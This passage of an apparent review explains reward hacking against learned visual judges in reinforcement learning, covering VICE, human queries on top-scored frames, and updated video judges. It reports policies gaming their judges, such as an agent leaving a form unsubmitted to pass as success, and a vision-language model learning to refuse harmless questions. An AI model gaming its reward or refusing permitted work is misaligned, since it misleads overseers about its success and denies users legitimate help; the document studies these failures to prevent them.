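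Such an agent could in principle also type "Order confirmed" into a blank document, as the image generator wrote the number of animals. An untrained agent would hardly ever do this, so training would have little to reinforce. Closing error messages is a more realistic danger, because agents routinely have to do it to continue working.

Suppose an agent has to submit a form, and sometimes closes the error message and leaves the form neatly completed but unsubmitted on the screen. If the judge accepts that screen as a success, training can make both this failure and real submissions more common, as happened with the wrong and right drawers. This can happen even if few of the recordings used to test the judge contain the failure.

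Developers can often base the reward on something better than the screen. In a test environment, a short program can check whether the file exists on the disk, whether the database contains exactly one order, and whether anything else has changed. This is usually far easier than fitting sensors to a robot's surroundings. On a website that someone else runs, the developer may have only the pages the agent can see, but may still be able to open the order history in a separate session that the agent doesn't control.

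### When the judge reads only an answer

Reward hacking with images can also occur when the policy produces no pictures. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy is a vision-language model that answers questions about images, and in most of the experiments simple rules score the text of its answer without using the image. The model was supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals, so the model learned to refuse harmless questions as well. A larger model, used only for evaluation, classified 42.6% of the smallest model's answers and 18.3% of the largest model's as reward hacking. Comparing the answer with keywords from a reference answer lowered these figures to 25.5% and 11.9%. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised the smallest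 model's figure slightly, to 27.7%, since a model can mention objects without having used the picture. In a separate experiment with charts, a vision-language judge checked the answer against the image during training, which reduced hacking. The failures under text-only rewards are weak evidence about how easily pictures fool a visual judge, because those rewards didn't use the image.

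## Updating the judge while the policy learns

Training changes what a policy does, so a judge that was accurate at the start can end up scoring frames unlike any it learned from. One remedy is to keep training the judge on the policy's newest behaviour.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* tested training a policy without updating the judge on new comparisons. The method normally collects comparisons between clips throughout training, but for this test Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the beginning. In the Atari game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

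The comparisons came from a program that had access to the true game score, so bad labels can't explain this. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and seldom wins a point, so the early clips probably taught the reward model a lot about losing points and very little about winning them. Clips of winning shots would have come later, from a better player, but by then the comparisons had stopped.

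The choice of clips for new comparisons also matters. The 2017 method trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons, then asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Every visited frame becomes a failure

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a way to update the judge without asking anyone for new labels. Their method, VICE, starts from examples of the finished task, such as photographs of a mug on a coaster. It then repeats three steps:

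1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the success examples from the policy's own states, all of which count as failures.
3. Train the policy to reach states that the classifier scores as successes.

Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a mug standing just in front of the coaster. The policy learns to leave the mug there, so the next round of negative examples contains many such frames. None of the success examples look like these frames, so the classifier learns to reject them, and the policy has to try something else. With a fixed classifier, someone would have to anticipate this failure and photograph it.

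The classifier has a particular form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the known probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and the classifier learns p. If both are 0.2, D is 0.5, meaning the classifier rates the state-action pair as equally likely to have come from the examples or the policy. The policy's reward is based on log p instead of D. Because the formula includes π separately, p doesn't have to change just because the policy takes an action more often.

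Fu and colleagues also let the designer specify whether success should occur at every time step, at a set time or at least once, which they expect to prevent some reward hacking. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up could dump the dirt and collect it again, but it gains nothing by doing so if it only needs to succeed once. The choice does not protect against a frame that is scored too high. If we read the invented scores for the cup and the shelf as probabilities, the chance of at least one success is 1.00 for the momentary pose and 0.997 for the genuine execution.

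VICE resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates pictures and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software package for training real robots, compares the policy to the generator and the reward classifier to the discriminator. A GAN's generator usually learns from how the discriminator's output would change with each pixel, whereas a robot policy gets only a score and has to find out by trial and error which movements raise it.

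GAN training ideally ends when the discriminator can no longer distinguish generated samples from real ones. For a robot, this would mean that its frames look just like the success examples, which is enough only if every frame that looks like them shows a success.

### Real successes among the failures

VICE labels even the policy's real successes as failures, so once the policy starts to succeed, the classifier receives the same kind of picture labeled as both a success and a failure.

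How much harm this does depends on the proportions. Suppose the policy's successes look just like the examples, and the classifier is as accurate as the labels allow. If the training batches contain n policy frames for every success example, and a share q of the policy frames show success, the score for a success is

D = 1 / (1 + nq).

This leaves out the actions for simplicity. A failure that resembles none of the examples scores 0.

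| Policy frames that show success | Score for a success, equal numbers (n = 1) | Score for a success, n = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | .99 | .25 |
| 50% | .67 | .007 |
| 100% | .50 | .003 |

With balanced batches, the score for a success never falls below .5, so the policy still does best by completing the task. Without them, a perfect classifier would still rank successes above failures, but only by a tiny margin. A real network could label every example a failure and be right on more than 99% of its training data. A ratio of 300 time steps to one success example is realistic, since one of the robot experiments described below had 25,000 time steps and 80 success examples.

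Balanced batches don't help if the examples of success are unrepresentative. Suppose a robot may put a book in either of two empty slots, and nine in ten examples show the book in the left one. If the policy now always succeeds but uses the right slot nine times in ten, a book on the right scores .1 and a book on the left scores .9, although both are correct. A book in a slot that never appears in the examples would score 0. Because the classifier compares the policy's frames with the examples, the examples have to cover the different ways of succeeding.

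If the collection of examples is small, the network can also memorise it and reject everything else. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* puts the number of examples VICE needs at up to several thousand in one passage and at around 50,000 for images in another.

If the classifier's negative examples come only from the latest policy, failures that the policy no longer produces drop out of the training data and may start to score well again. Keeping the old frames in the training data prevents this.

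### Asking about the highest-scored frames

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples by asking a person a few questions during training. The procedure is simple:

1. Train the policy on the classifier's scores for a fixed number of time steps.
2. Find the frame with the highest score since the last question.
3. Ask the person whether it shows success.
4. Add the frame and the answer to the classifier's training data, retrain it and continue.

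The more usual rule is to ask about the frames the classifier is least certain about, but Singh and colleagues found that this didn't work very well. They wanted to remove false positives rather than classify every frame correctly. Training pushes the policy towards high-scoring frames, so the errors it can exploit are among them. Those frames are also the most likely to show real successes, which are rare early in training.

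They then combined the questions with VICE. A "no" changes nothing, because the frame already counts as a failure. A "yes" adds the frame to the success examples, although it also stays among the failures. The person's answers therefore help with the weakness described above by adding successes that the policy found and the original photographs may not cover.

The team also made VICE practical for a real robot. The original version learns only from the policy's latest attempts and needs millions of time steps. The new version stores and reuses all past experience, recalculating the reward with the current classifier each time. An old false positive therefore loses its reward as soon as the classifier learns to reject it.

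The robot arm had three tasks, with only a camera image as input: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book into an empty slot on a shelf. Each task had 80 success examples. Training took about 90 minutes for the mug, four hours for the cloth and three hours for the book.

| Task | Questions asked | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
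|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

"VICE only" is the team's new version without questions. Each success rate comes from ten trials. In simulation, where the team repeated every training run five times, results with only VICE or only questions varied a lot between runs, so the middle columns might change if someone repeated the experiment. The contrast between the fixed classifier and the full method is much more convincing because it holds in all three tasks.

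But the zeros don't prove that the policies exploited the fixed classifier, because the paper doesn't report the classifier's scores alongside true success. A simulated task, opening a cabinet door, suggests that some policies may have received too little useful reward. In that task, policies trained on the true outcome failed in all runs but one, just like those trained with the fixed classifier. A robot trained on the true outcome gets no reward until it has opened the door, which it may never do by chance.

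Some of the benefit may therefore come from smoother scores. Singh and colleagues trained the classifier partly on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportions, so that its score rises gradually between failure and success. This helped greatly with the door and with picking up a ball, but made pushing slightly worse.

### Fixed classifiers that worked

Many robot projects still train a classifier once and never update it. *SERL* offers both VICE and an ordinary classifier trained on chosen successes and failures, but none of its three main tasks used VICE. The reward came from the position of the robot's hand in the task of inserting a component into a circuit board, and from an ordinary classifier in the tasks of routing a cable and moving an object between two bins. The trained policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

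*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, September 2026) still used a fixed classifier for each of four insertion tasks. Before training the policy, a person steered the robot through short attempts and held down a button whenever the picture showed success. This produced about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative frames per task. The negatives deliberately included near misses, such as a memory module that was only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. During training, the policy received a reward of 1 if the classifier's score was above 0.85 and 0 otherwise. The final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials.

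These near misses serve the same purpose as the negatives in VICE, but a person has to think of them beforehand. That is feasible for a memory module because it can go wrong in only a few ways near its slot. Johannsmeier and Narang credit the near misses with reducing false positives, though their experiments compare robot controllers and methods of guiding the arm, not classifiers.

The policies in both projects also had less opportunity to find a classifier's mistakes. They started with 20 demonstrations, whereas Singh's team provided only pictures of the result. In *PAKT*, an operator also took over whenever the policy became unsafe, lost alignment or did poorly. The operator would probably soon have stopped a policy that was collecting reward for a half-inserted module. The good results therefore support using fixed classifiers for narrow, supervised tasks, but are little evidence that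 they would work for a robot exploring by itself.

### Retraining a judge of video

The GAN approach suits video generation because real videos provide plenty of positive examples. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to restore motion that video generators often lose during fine-tuning. Its judge learns to tell real videos from generated ones using measurements of how pixels move between frames, and it keeps learning from the generator's newest videos during training.

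For the best possible judge and equal numbers of real and generated videos, the score of a video x is

r(x) = log(p_real(x) / p_gen(x)),

where the two probabilities measure how common such a video is in each set. Suppose a kind of motion makes up 10% of real videos and 5% of generated ones. Its score is log 2, or about 0.7. If the generator comes to produce it 40% of the time, an updated judge scores it at log 0.25, or about −1.4, while a fixed judge would still give 0.7. An exploitable feature thus loses its value as it spreads. Labelling good generated videos as fake does less harm here than in the robot tasks, because the aim is to match the mix of real videos.

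Leaving the judge fixed had the clearest effect under strong optimisation. The score the judge gave rose over nine rounds of training, but after the fifth round, separate ratings fell from 83.4 to 81.3 for appearance and from 88.1 to 83.1 for motion.

Ye and colleagues also compared fixed and updated judges under milder optimisation, first with a judge of motion between neighbouring frames, then with a second judge that follows points through the whole video. The last column measures the statistical distance between generated and real videos, so lower is better.

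| Judge | Appearance | Motion | Distance from real videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (generator before training) | 83.68 | 85.89 | 396 |
| One judge, fixed | 82.53 | 87.18 | 472 |
| One judge, updated | 83.06 | 87.28 | 451 |
| Two judges, fixed | 82.48 | 89.31 | 460 |
| Two judges, updated | 83.63 | 86.98 | 402 |

Updating one judge recovered about half of the lost appearance rating and kept the gain in motion. With two judges, updating recovered nearly all of the appearance rating but lost about two thirds of the motion gain. Some of that motion gain may have been false, since another measure of motion improved when the judges were updated. Ye and colleagues conclude that updating prevents reward hacking but does not itself improve motion. Their distance measure is weak support for this conclusion, because they warn that it is insensitive to motion and favours the look of single frames.

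Unlike an ordinary GAN, *SHIFT* gives its generator only a score from the judge, much as a robot gets. Ye and colleagues argue that this avoids the instability of training two networks directly against each other.

### Updating a vision-language judge

The vision-language judges in the robot experiments described earlier, such as Robometer and the one in Demo2Reward, stayed fixed while the policies trained.

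A vision-language judge would be harder to update than Singh's classifier, which has two convolutional layers and is small enough to retrain many times during an experiment. The judge is far larger, and repeatedly training it on one drawer task could make it worse at judging other tasks. If it runs on another company's servers, a developer may be able to change only its instructions.

Updating the judge could help considerably because it can correct misreadings. A picture of the wrong drawer open looks different from every picture of the right one open. With VICE, each time the robot opened the wrong drawer, the picture would enter the training data as a failure, and the classifier wouldn't have to understand the instruction to learn the difference. An earlier classifier trained on labelled drawer executions succeeded, which gives some reason to expect this to work.

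It would take less compute to leave the large model unchanged and train a small classifier for the task alongside it. A person could label the executions that the large model scores highest, as in Singh's method. This would give up part of the large model's main advantage, its ability to judge a new task without examples.

### Errors that updating misses

Updating the judge corrects an error only after the policy has reached it. In the mug experiment, the person answered one question every three or four minutes, and the robot could keep practising a mistake between questions. That is acceptable for a misplaced mug but not for a failure that breaks something the first time. If the highest-scored frames at the end of training all show real successes, this is good evidence about that policy in that scene. It is much weaker evidence that the judge is safe to use with another policy, which may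 reach errors that the first one never reached.

The new labels also have to be correct. VICE labels each image by its source, which is always known but isn't the same as whether the image shows success or failure. Singh's method relies on a person to judge the image, so it can fail in the same way as the 2017 grasping experiment. If the person accepts an image of a hand that merely covers the object, the classifier is then trained on that image as an example of success.

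Even with correct labels, a classifier can't distinguish two states that produce the same image. Suppose every success example shows that image, and the policy produces it in 60% of its frames without ever doing the task. With balanced batches, VICE gives the image a score of 1/1.6, or about .63. If the policy produces nothing else, the score falls to .5, still far above the 0 for a visibly failed attempt. The policy's images then match the success examples, as a GAN generator's output is meant to match real data, and the classifier has no visible difference left to learn.

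The person could walk over to the robot and check whether it is holding the object. If three in ten frames with that image turned out to be real grasps, a classifier trained on those answers alone would score the image at 0.3, whether the grasp was real or fake.
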